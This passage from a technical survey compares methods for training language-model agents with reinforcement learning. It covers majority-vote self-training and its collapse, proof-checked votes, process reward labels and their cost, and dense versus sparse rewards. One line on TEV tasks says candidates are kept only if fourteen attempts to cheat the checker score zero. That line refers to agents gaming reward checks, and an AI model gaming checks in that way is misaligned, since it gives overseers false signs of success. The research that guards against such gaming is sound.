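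They also flipped some of the true rewards on purpose. Flipping about 20% at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share according to response length reduced the cosine between the corrupted and true updates from 1 to 0.29. At about 31%, the cosine was slightly negative. Self-certainty, with a cosine of 0.90, did worse than majority voting because it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

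In one run, training a model on its own majority votes corrected some of its mistakes on problems outside the training set. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling without training would have corrected. But on the full test set of 500 problems, majority-vote accuracy over 64 attempts rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on correct answers.

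These results are compatible with the later collapse. Wilson and colleagues examined only the first 20 steps, and even there, errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. A model that gives the same answer to every problem is an extreme case of shared error. The two papers differ more on reusing problems. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems because errors could accumulate when problems are repeated, whereas He and colleagues' model was stable when it practised repeatedly on the same 32 problems.

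Ye and colleagues try to prevent the collapse by computing the reward from a vote over the answers but training the model only on the reasoning that precedes them. The model therefore cannot raise its reward simply by making a popular answer more probable. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 43.3%, compared with 41.4% for majority voting and 43.9% for training on correct answers. The model can still learn reasoning that leads to a popular wrong answer.

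### Letting a proof or a few labels correct the vote

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote only to nominate an answer. A program then translates the problem and the nominated answer into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and tries to prove the answer correct. If it succeeds, the attempts that gave that answer get a reward of 1. This takes one proof attempt per problem, and nobody has to supply the correct answer.

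If the prover finds no proof, the answer may be wrong or the prover may have failed. JURY-RL then gives the majority answer a slightly negative reward and divides the remaining reward among the other answers according to their popularity. For a mathematics problem with the same five-two-one split as the Utzon vote, each of the five majority attempts gets −0.002, each of the two runner-up attempts gets +0.108 and the single remaining attempt gets −0.204. The rewards add up to zero. The runner-up benefits whether or not it is right, so this part of the method is a way to keep the model exploring.

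Averaged over nine benchmarks, JURY-RL scored within 0.4 points of training on correct answers for all three models tested, and 0.9 to 2.8 points above majority voting. Using its fallback after a failed proof scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher than giving no reward.

Another comparison is harder to interpret because two methods that should give identical rewards produced different scores. When the fallback rewarded the unproved majority, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 34.2% and solved none of the problems from two competitions, while plain majority voting averaged 41.4%. By the paper's formula, both methods reward the majority answer whether or not a proof succeeds. The choice of checkpoint may explain the gap. Ye and colleagues, who report the same majority-vote scores, used the best checkpoint for methods that collapsed late.

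The proofs are also reliable only if the translation into Lean is accurate. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for a language model judge. Few agent tasks allow a formal proof. For example, Lean can't prove which hill in Denmark is the highest unless someone first supplies the heights.

Buying a few correct answers works more widely. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, first removed every problem with a wrong majority from training, which kept the model stable. The collapse therefore came mainly from wrong votes. They then asked which wrong votes are most worth correcting, and measured this by the distance between the advantages from the vote and those from the correct answer:

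gap = ‖A_true − A_vote‖

For the Utzon vote, the gap is about 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7 for eight attempts. If all eight attempts had been wrong, the true advantages would all be zero and the gap would be only 2.8. A label is most useful when some attempts are right but the majority outvotes them.

Computing the gap requires the correct answer, so two small classifiers predict the gap from features such as the spread of the answers, their lengths and the model's internal states. The trainer keeps the votes that seem reliable, obtains correct answers for the problems with the largest predicted gaps, and discards the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when the trainer obtains correct answers for 20% of the problems.

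| Model size | Majority vote | 20% labelled at random, votes for the rest | 20% chosen by the classifiers | All labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Random labels barely helped while the wrong votes stayed in the training data. Training only on the randomly labelled problems worked better than mixing them with votes.

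### Step credit for agents without an answer

All these methods reward whole attempts, so they don't solve the agent's credit assignment problem. Zhang and colleagues do check which of the sampled answers the model assigns the highest probability after each step of a mathematics solution, and they reward attempts in which the model settles early on the answer it finally gives. But all attempts with the same answer share this reward, so it doesn't show which step helped.

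*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* gives each turn its own reward. The method, SIOP, makes four attempts at a question and puts two answers in the same cluster if a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. "25 May 1965" and "May 25, 1965", for example, belong together. Each cluster c then gets a weight

q(c) ∝ m(c) · exp(η · s(c))

where m(c) is the cluster's share of the attempts, η is a constant (1 in the experiments), and s(c) measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the pages that the agent retrieved support the answer. The reward for a turn is

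rₜ = q(c) · [log p(c after turn t) − log p(c before turn t)]

Here c is the cluster that contains the attempt's final answer. A frozen copy of the policy estimates the probability p of this cluster from up to three wordings of the answer. The last turn also earns a bonus for ending in a cluster with a high weight. The trainer normalises the rewards within the group, and each turn's advantage is the sum of its reward and those of all later turns.

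If the retrieved pages support all three answers equally well in the eight attempts at the Utzon question, the weights are 0.625 for Himmelbjerget and 0.25 for Møllehøj. A search that finds the travel page and raises the probability of Himmelbjerget from 0.1 to 0.8 gets a reward of 0.625 × log 8 ≈ 1.30. If the survey heights raise the probability of Møllehøj by the same factor, the search that found them gets only 0.25 × log 8 ≈ 0.52.

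The evidence term, s(c), is supposed to prevent this. The minority answer overtakes the majority if its support is higher by more than log(5/2) ≈ 0.92, which is almost the full range of the scale. With the four attempts used in the experiments, overturning a three-to-one majority would require a difference of more than log 3 ≈ 1.10, which is beyond that range, so the evidence can never do it. Support is also averaged over all turns, including early searches that mention neither hill. The inference model only compares an answer with the retrieved text, so an outdated page that calls Himmelbjerget the highest hill counts as good evidence.

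The agents trained for 300 steps on three sets of search questions, with at most five turns per attempt, and were tested on seven sets. The table shows the average share of answers that matched the reference exactly. EMPO, like SIOP, groups answers by meaning, but it rewards each attempt as a whole, according to the size of its answer's group.

| Method | Needs correct answers | 4 billion | 8 billion |
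|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL (majority vote) | No | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| EMPO | No | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| SIOP | No | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GRPO | Yes | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| IGPO | Yes | 36.9% | 40.1% |

SIOP was the best answer-free method at both sizes and equalled GRPO with the larger model. IGPO, which rewards changes in the probability of the true answer, scored higher. With the smaller model, SIOP's lead over EMPO depended on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several pages. SIOP scored 6.6 points higher on that set, and without it EMPO's average would have been slightly higher. The averages have no error bars, so a lead of about one point is weak evidence. Removing the turn rewards lowered the smaller model's average from 36.0% to 34.6%, and removing the evidence term lowered it to 34.7%.

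A sample attempt shows how noisy the turn rewards can be. The question asked for the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. The first search identified him but also returned a page about an unrelated chemist, and the search received a reward of −1.45. The second search found the date and received 0.20, and writing the answer received 2.79. Because later rewards count towards earlier turns, the first search still has a positive total of 1.54 before normalisation.

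SIOP made each training step take 23% longer. It is still unclear whether SIOP avoids the later collapse, because the most stable majority-vote run in He and colleagues' experiments lasted three times as long as these runs before it failed.

### Testing the condition before training

Training without answers works if the model's confident answers are usually right when training starts and the wrong ones have little in common. Confidence doesn't have to match correctness on every task, because unrelated errors largely cancel within a batch.

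He and colleagues used the collapse as a test. Their Model Collapse Step is the number of majority-vote training steps before fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true rewards. Among seven models from three families, those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. The training needs no correct answers, but detecting the collapse as defined requires the true rewards, even though He and colleagues list the test as needing no correct answers.

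A simpler check requires no training. A developer could take a few hundred similar tasks with known answers, sample eight or more attempts at each, and sort the tasks by the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. Near-unanimous answers should be right far more often than those with split votes. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the share of tasks with a correct majority answer is at most 3.5 percentage points. It also helps to read the majority answers that were wrong and look for a common cause, such as one outdated website or a tendency to trust the first search result.

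Both tests need some correct answers. In a field where nobody can supply them, the developer has to run the tests on easier or older tasks and assume that the model's confidence is just as reliable on the new ones.

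## What step labels cost and how good the cheap ones are

Step labels for process reward models (PRMs) can come from people, sampled continuations or another language model. Some PRMs instead learn from final results which steps were bad. The sources differ in price and in what they measure. People usually label whether a step is correct, whereas sampled continuations are used to estimate its value.

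### How OpenAI collected 800,000 human labels

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, a set of human labels for model-written solutions to MATH problems. Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, where neutral meant correct and reasonable but making no progress. They could see the final answer but not a worked solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards its method.

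At first, the labellers chose among several versions of each step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow and repetitive, and it produced only about 5% of the data. In the second phase, they labelled the steps of complete solutions, stopping at the first negative step. In each of ten rounds, a program picked the wrong-answer solutions that the current PRM scored highest, and the researchers then retrained the PRM on the new labels. In a smaller experiment where a model replaced the labellers, picking convincing wrong solutions made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as picking at random.

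Before joining the second phase, each labeller answered 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them. The researchers also mixed 10 to 20 test problems into every round and removed labellers whose work became too poor. They collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions.

At an assumed 30 seconds per label and $20 an hour, labeling the full set would have taken about 9,000 hours and cost about $180,000. Fewer people are qualified to label harder mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a set of step labels for solutions to recent open-ended problems, took over 500 hours of human work.

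### The price of reading an agent's attempt

*MAADBench* (2026) estimates the cost of several data sets in which people or models marked errors in agents' attempts, again at $20 an hour. For TRAIL, one person spent an average of 35 minutes on each attempt and four others spent 20 minutes each checking the result, or about $38 per attempt. For Who&When, experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 attempts, or about $9.20 per attempt. *Counsel* (2026) reports that even reviewing errors a model has already flagged takes 20 to 30 minutes per attempt.

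These data sets are for diagnosing failures, not for training PRMs, but they give a rough price range. Labelling 75,000 attempts, as many as in PRM800K, would cost between $0.7 million and $2.9 million. A large developer could afford that once, but the labels would go out of date as training changed the policy.

Researchers now often have a model draft the step labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers more than 63,000 steps by coding agents and describes labeling them entirely by hand as "prohibitively expensive". Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people checked each attempt and decided the final labels.

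Outcome labels can also take a lot of work if no program can check the result. *OSReward* (2026) needed roughly 800 hours of human work to judge whole attempts by computer-using agents.

### Monte Carlo labels

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a Monte Carlo method, which labels a step by randomly sampling continuations from it. A model called the completer writes the continuations. A step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation does and 0 otherwise.

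The two labels can differ sharply for the same step. In the Utzon example, two of eight continuations succeeded after the search that found the old travel page, so the soft label for that search is 0.25, down from 0.5 for the previous one. The hard label is 1, the same as for every other search in the attempt.

Wang and colleagues labeled 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. More continuations brought the soft labels closer to the human ones but made the hard labels worse, because a single lucky continuation is enough to mark a bad step as good.

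The labels were good enough for training. Using the resulting PRM as a reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 81.8%. On MATH, the PRM was also better at choosing among solutions than one trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their dataset being four times as large, and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, which writes differently from the open models they tested. Cheap labels on outputs from the model the PRM will score can therefore be more useful than careful labels on another model's outputs.

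The method is much more expensive for agents. Sampling eight continuations at each turn of a 30-turn attempt takes 240 partial rollouts, or about as much generation as 120 complete attempts. At 2,000 tokens per turn, roughly the average in the software-engineering setup mentioned earlier, that is about 7 million tokens. At $1 per million tokens, this costs about $7, not far below the $9.20 for human experts.

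Many real environments also can't be returned to their state at turn 17. Suppose an agent arranging a trip has by then emailed a hotel and paid a deposit. Eight continuations would need eight copies of the hotel's booking system, each with the deposit already paid. Repeating the first 16 turns would send the email and pay the deposit again. Restoring a snapshot of the agent's own computer wouldn't undo the changes on other people's machines. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives wrongly sent emails and deleted files as examples of irreversible actions.

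### When a good step gets a bad label

Even with unlimited sampling, a Monte Carlo label measures the completer's chance of success from a step, not whether the step is correct. A strong completer may correct a mistake, so the wrong step gets a good label, while a weak completer may fail after a correct step, so that step gets a bad label.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, compared PRMs trained on different step labels. They trained two PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, using labels from eight continuations per step for one and labels from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that read each solution and judged its steps for the other. They trained a third PRM on PRM800K.

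Their main test was ProcessBench (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of 3,400 solutions to math problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. A PRM has to find the earliest wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on solutions with a mistake and on solutions without one, so a PRM that accepts everything scores zero. Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked each solution for mistakes, and up to two more were added if they disagreed. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three annotators agreed.

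| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Correct answers, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding mistakes and used the least data. Human labels cover different problems and solutions, so only the two middle rows can be compared directly. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the test, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted only 54.4% of the fully correct solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels accepted 95.4%. We would expect this gap if the completer often fails to reach the right answer from correct steps on hard problems.

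The last column gives almost the opposite ranking, but the differences are small, and a majority vote scored higher than all four, at 66.2%. Choosing among eight solutions tests only whether the final answer is right, so a PRM isn't penalized for approving a solution that reaches the right answer despite a wrong step. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct answers, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

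### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, Monte Carlo continuations and the judge. They kept a solution only if both methods placed the mistake at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

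With filtered labels, their final 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K and 61.2 for the 72-billion-parameter judge when prompted to do the task directly. A PRM can therefore become more accurate than the model that labelled its data if the filter removes enough of the mistakes. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 87.9 without task-specific training.

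The filter is harder to use for agents because it needs Monte Carlo labels as well as the judge's. Producing Monte Carlo labels requires restarting the environment, so a developer who can't do that has only the judge's labels.

### Models as judges of agents

Fan and colleagues measured how well models judge agents' steps. They collected 1,000 attempts at search, tool-use and customer-service tasks. Two experts labelled each attempt, covering 8,509 steps in total, and agreed on 89.1% of them. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake.

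The best of 20 judge models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps but found the first error, or correctly reported none, in only 65.8% of attempts. Agreement on steps is higher partly because a judge that spots one late consequence of an error can usually spot the rest. The judges were also too generous, and they often confused exploratory steps, such as the travel-page search in the Utzon example, with helpful or harmful ones.

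These models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since. A small number of human labels can also make a judge much more accurate. Training a model on 800 of the attempts raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%.

Judges are also fast enough to use during training. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model usually labels a whole attempt with one call. An 8-billion-parameter annotator on a single GPU was about as fast as a commercial service, with training steps of 506 and 512 seconds. Generating the agent's attempts took about 75% of that time. These times were observed on shared machines, not in a controlled comparison, but they suggest that labelling no longer has to slow training down.

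### Learning which step to blame

The cheapest approach uses only final results. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) assume that a solution is right only if every step is right. After each step t, their PRM estimates the probability pₜ that the solution so far contains a mistake. Training combines these estimates into one prediction for the whole solution and compares it with the final result.

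The obvious way to combine them is to take the largest. This failed, because the last estimate covers the whole solution and can predict the result by itself. The PRM learned to make a useful prediction at the end and gave every earlier step a trivial score. Jia and colleagues therefore use a weighted average:

P = Σₜ wₜpₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

High estimates count for more, but every step keeps some influence. Suppose the estimates after four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which places the mistake at step 3. P is about 0.65 with α = 1 and about 0.89 with α = 0.2. P moves toward the largest estimate as α shrinks and toward the plain average of 0.5 as α grows.

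With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this method averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, the highest among the methods Jia and colleagues trained without human step labels. An implicit PRM scored 32.5 and Math-Shepherd's method scored 27.8. Jia's team chose α using the MATH part of ProcessBench, so the result depended on some step labels. The 40.2 is also far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from the same base model with PRM800K.

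Solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps may explain part of this gap. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues used human step labels to determine whether each solution was sound throughout, then trained a PRM on only that one label per solution. It did almost as well as a PRM trained on the step labels. Correct answers reached through faulty steps may therefore be a bigger problem than working out which step is wrong.

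Agents break the weakest-link rule more often, because a good agent recovers from bad turns. The successful Utzon attempt included a useless search, yet the rule treats all its searches as sound. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for recovery. For each step, their PRM estimates the probability b that the step breaks a sound solution and the probability c that it repairs a faulty one. If g is the probability that the solution was sound before the step, the new probability is

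g′ = g(1 − b) + (1 − g)c

If g is 0.95 and the next step has b = 0.6 and c = 0, g falls to 0.38. If the step after that has b = 0.05 and c = 0.9, g recovers to about 0.92. Outcome labels can train the final g and step labels the earlier values, and training needed only 20% of PRM800K. On average, the resulting PRM beat the Qwen team's by 5.6% in beam search and by 2.1% as a reward for reinforcement learning. These tests were in mathematics, not on agents.

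### Whether money can still buy better labels

Disagreement between human annotators is the best evidence that cost is no longer the main obstacle. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for the step that caused each of about 1,000 long agent attempts to fail. When two students studied the same attempt, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. More labels of this kind would not teach a PRM which choice was right.

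Careful annotation can reduce disagreement. Fan and colleagues' annotators passed a test, followed detailed rules and could consult official solutions and model-written labels. A separate group without the model-written labels still matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps. In *Failure as a Process*, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94. Developers can therefore improve labels partly by paying for more expert time, but that time is most expensive for the difficult tasks where they need labels most.

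Validity looks like the harder problem for long attempts. Fan and colleagues' attempts averaged fewer than 16 steps, and their annotators judged each step instead of choosing one to blame. *MAADBench* also cites evidence that failures in multi-agent systems often have more than one plausible cause. When they do, no amount of expert time will produce a single correct label. A step's effect on the chance of success is still well defined, but measuring it requires running continuations, which is expensive or impossible for agents.

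## Whether sparse outcome rewards hold agents back

Step labels for agents are expensive, and some steps have no single correct label, so it matters how much worse agents learn from outcomes alone. With GRPO, the disadvantage is greatest when every attempt at a task fails, because the attempts all get the same reward and provide no signal to learn from.

### How often every attempt fails

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, a group of G attempts has no success with probability (1 − p)^G. With p = 0.05 and G = 16, this is 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.44, so about 44% of groups give the policy no gradient.

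| Chance of success, p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 0.001 | 99% | 98% | 94% |

These figures assume that all tasks are equally hard. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest, its average success rate is still 5%, but 59% of groups of 16 contain no successes.

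Larger groups are less likely to contain only failures, but they don't make successes more common. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 1,600 attempts produce about 16 successes, whether the trainer runs 200 groups of eight or 25 groups of 64. The basic difficulty with a sparse reward is that each success takes 1/p attempts on average.

Agents usually succeed less often on longer tasks. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an idealised task of T steps that succeeds only if every step is right, each with probability q. The average gradient from an outcome reward is then q^(T−1) times the gradient from rewarding each correct step. With q = 0.95, this factor is 0.38 for 20 steps and 0.04 for 64. GRPO makes up part of the difference when it divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which magnifies rare successes. The gap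 is also smaller for agents that can undo their mistakes.

### A model that could not recover

Identical rewards can stop training even on tasks the agent used to solve. In *CIGPO*, Dou (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions from HotpotQA by reading documents from a fixed pool, in at most three turns. An attempt in the wrong format scored −2.0. Under GRPO with outcome rewards, the share of wrongly formatted attempts fell from 59% to 21% in the first 50 steps, then rose to 91% by step 100 and 100% by step 150. By step 200, every attempt in the training log scored −2.0, so the advantages and the policy-gradient loss were all zero.

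Dou's alternative also gives each reading turn a belief-change reward from a frozen model, much as TRACE does. With these rewards, only 12% of attempts had the wrong format at the end. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, reached 0.518, compared with 0.430 for GRPO's best checkpoint.

The deadlock explains why the model couldn't recover, but not why it began to break the format, since rewards still differed within many groups at that point. Each group also had only two attempts. When 91% of attempts are in the wrong format, both attempts in a pair will be wrong 82% of the time, but all 16 in a larger group will be wrong only 20% of the time. Dou acknowledges that the small groups may have contributed, and ran each method only once.

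### What a total reveals about its parts

In theory, a learner can often work out step rewards from totals. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, H. They start from a fixed collection of n attempts and suppose that the learner sees only each attempt's total reward. The learner looks for a step-reward function whose sums match these totals as closely as possible, then uses it in place of the missing step rewards. Up to a constant, the error in the estimated value of a policy π is at most

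H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. For every state and action, it compares how often π reaches that state and takes that action with how often the policy that collected the data did so, and C is the largest of these ratios.

The result is surprising because a trajectory's estimated total can be right even when one step is scored too high and another too low. Trajectories that meet in the same state limit such errors. Suppose routes A and B lead to a state, and routes C and D lead on from it. If the estimated totals are right for all four combinations, the errors on A and B must be equal, because C can follow either one. Likewise, the errors on C and D must be equal. The remaining errors therefore don't affect the choice between A and B or between C and D.

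An LLM agent's different trajectories may never reach the same state. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie note that when the state is all the text so far, covering states essentially means covering whole trajectories. Suppose that at each of 20 turns, a new policy chooses the right action with probability 0.9 and the old one did so with probability 0.45. C is 2 if the agent's earlier actions don't affect which states it faces, but 2²⁰, or about a million, if every transcript is a separate state. GiGPO also depends on repeated states.

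The theorem is even less useful for an agent that has never succeeded. If success requires an action that never occurs in the data, C is infinite and the bound is useless. Every observed total reward is zero, so a function that gives zero to every step fits the data perfectly.

In the theorem's setting, seeing the step rewards wouldn't help this agent either. The step rewards are never negative and add up to the total, so a total of zero means every step reward was zero. The theorem compares two ways of reporting the same reward. It doesn't show whether adding information that the outcome doesn't contain would help, as when a developer rewards an agent for repairing one of three files in a failed attempt.

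The polynomial factors can also be large. For a given error, the upper bound on the number of attempts grows with H³, which is 1,000 for 10 steps and about 262,000 for 64. Real learners may need far fewer attempts than this bound.

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that collect their own data. The team includes all three researchers who proved the earlier theorem. The number of attempts their algorithm needs also grows with H³ times a measure of how hard the environment is to cover. The algorithm explores by acting on the most optimistic estimates that its data allow. GRPO doesn't explore this way, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

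Chen and colleagues also prove that learning from outcome rewards alone can take exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards, even on a task with only two steps. In the problem they construct, an outcome-only learner needs a number of attempts exponential in d, the dimension of the reward function. With step rewards, existing algorithms need only about d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy.

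*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies a setting between outcome rewards and step rewards, where the learner gets one yes-or-no verdict on each of m segments of an attempt. Its bound on the learner's losses contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where H is the number of steps in an attempt and r_max is the largest reward for one step. If H·r_max is 20, the factor is about 22,000 with one segment and 12 with four. A matching lower bound shows that an exponential dependence on segment length is unavoidable in the worst case, so adding a few checkpoints could help a great deal.

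### Partial credit for travel plans

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, tested reward density directly. Their agents used TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with six search tools. A plan succeeds only if it follows every common-sense rule, such as not inventing hotels, and meets all the user's requirements, such as a budget. The researchers kept the training data, starting models and settings the same and compared four rewards:

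- *dense*, which adds the share of checks passed in each category to bonuses for passing a whole category and for complete success
- *semi-sparse*, which keeps only the bonuses
- *sparse*, which rewards only complete success
- *staged*, which moves from the dense reward to the sparse one during training.

All four rewards are given once, after the agent submits its plan, so the study tests partial credit for the result rather than credit for individual turns. The table's last column gives the largest model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks, where its only tool was a Wikipedia search.

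| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Outside benchmarks, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Sparse | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Staged | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards alone are suboptimal, and that small models do best with staged rewards and larger ones with dense rewards. But models trained with the sparse reward scored within 3.3 points of the best at every size, while reinforcement learning with any of the four rewards added at least 23 points. At 7 billion parameters, the dense reward's 1.9-point lead over the sparse reward is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.2 points with 1,000 test queries. The dense reward's 5.8-point lead over the staged reward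 is more convincing, although a second training run might give a different gap.

The largest model did worse on the outside benchmarks after reinforcement learning with the dense reward than before it. Bamboogle, one of the seven sets, accounts for about a third of that model's 6.2-point gap between the dense and semi-sparse rewards. The ranking of the rewards also changes with model size. The staged reward did worst with the smallest model, at 16.9%, and best with the middle one, at 35.0%. The semi-sparse reward was first or second at all three sizes, so density doesn't seem to have a simple effect on transfer.

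The sparse reward probably did well because the agents had first learned from about 1,200 successful demonstrations, which had already solved much of the problem that a dense reward is supposed to solve. Before that training, none of the three models solved more than 0.1% of the test queries, and over 99% of groups of eight attempts would have contained no success. After it, if all queries were equally hard, that share would have fallen to 56% for the smallest model, 35% for the middle one and 17% for the largest.

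### TEV: comparing files with a hidden answer

On some tasks, a program can measure partial progress without relying on a model's judgement. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 such tasks by working backwards from the answer. For a data-repair task, their program generates a complete, correct set of records and a graph of the stages needed to process them. It then writes the records to files and damages them in known ways, for example by duplicating some and deleting others. The program gives the agent the damaged files and keeps the correct version.

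After every turn, the program compares the agent's files with the correct results of each stage. A stage's credit can't exceed the credit of any stage it depends on, so an agent can't earn much for a final table built on bad data. The progress score, Φ, is the weighted average of these credits. Suppose there are four stages with equal weight. The first two score 1.0 and 0.5, the third depends on both and scores 0.9, and the agent hasn't started the fourth. The third stage's credit is capped at 0.5, so Φ is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

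Each turn earns 0.25 times the change in Φ, and a successful submission adds 1. A passing attempt therefore gets 1.25 in total, and a failing one gets at most 0.25. In one group of eight attempts at a warehouse task, an outcome reward would have given every attempt zero. The agent submitted incomplete work in two of them, ran out of context in five, and in the other finished the warehouse but never submitted it.

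In the ablation, a 9-billion-parameter model was trained on the same tasks with each reward, then tested on a separate set of computing and mathematics tasks.

| Training | Average score | Solved at first attempt | Solved within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% |
| Outcome plus changes in Φ | 0.29 | 7% | 11% |
| Outcome plus Φ itself at every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% |

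Outcome-only training produced no measurable improvement here, and each step took nearly twice as much computing time as with progress rewards. But the percentages are consistent with a test of only 18 tasks, in which case the gain from 6% to 11% would be one extra task. Hu and colleagues also motivate the method with the 66% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail when p = 0.05, but they trained with groups of 24, for which the chance is 29%.

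The reward in the last row credits the agent again at every turn for progress it has already made. With this reward, more attempts ran out of context before the agent submitted anything. This fits another result by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, who prove that the advantages of any policy can safely serve as step rewards, whereas Q-values can lead to a worse policy. Like a Q-value, Φ measures how good the agent's position is, not how much the last action improved it.

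Building tasks for this method takes a lot of work. Each kind of task needs a generator, reference solutions, a strict final check and a separate progress scorer. A task enters the training set only if fourteen attempts to cheat all score zero. Coding agents helped write the generators, but someone still has to know what a correct result looks like at every stage.

### T1: counting the tests that pass

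Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, use a simpler measure for an agent that works in a Linux terminal: the number of tests that pass after each attempt, divided by 20. An agent that passes 10 of 20 tests scores 0.5, while one that passes all four tests of a smaller task scores 0.2. They chose a count over a percentage because harder tasks had more tests, and each test was meant to represent a similar amount of work.

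As with the travel plans, the agent receives a reward only at the end of an attempt. PPO's value network then estimates how much each part contributed.

Training with this reward raised the model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%. An earlier run with a pass/fail reward had raised it only from 43.8% to 47.2%, but that run also used different tasks, a less well-trained starting model and a value network that had not been trained in advance. Yang and colleagues say they have not yet run a comparison that changes only the reward.

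With the same tasks and the same test-count reward, GRPO scored 51.7% after 10 steps and again after 20, while PPO had reached 56.2% after 10. Twenty steps is a short trial, but partial credit alone evidently didn't make training work well. GRPO also had to make several attempts at each task, so it saw fewer different tasks per step.

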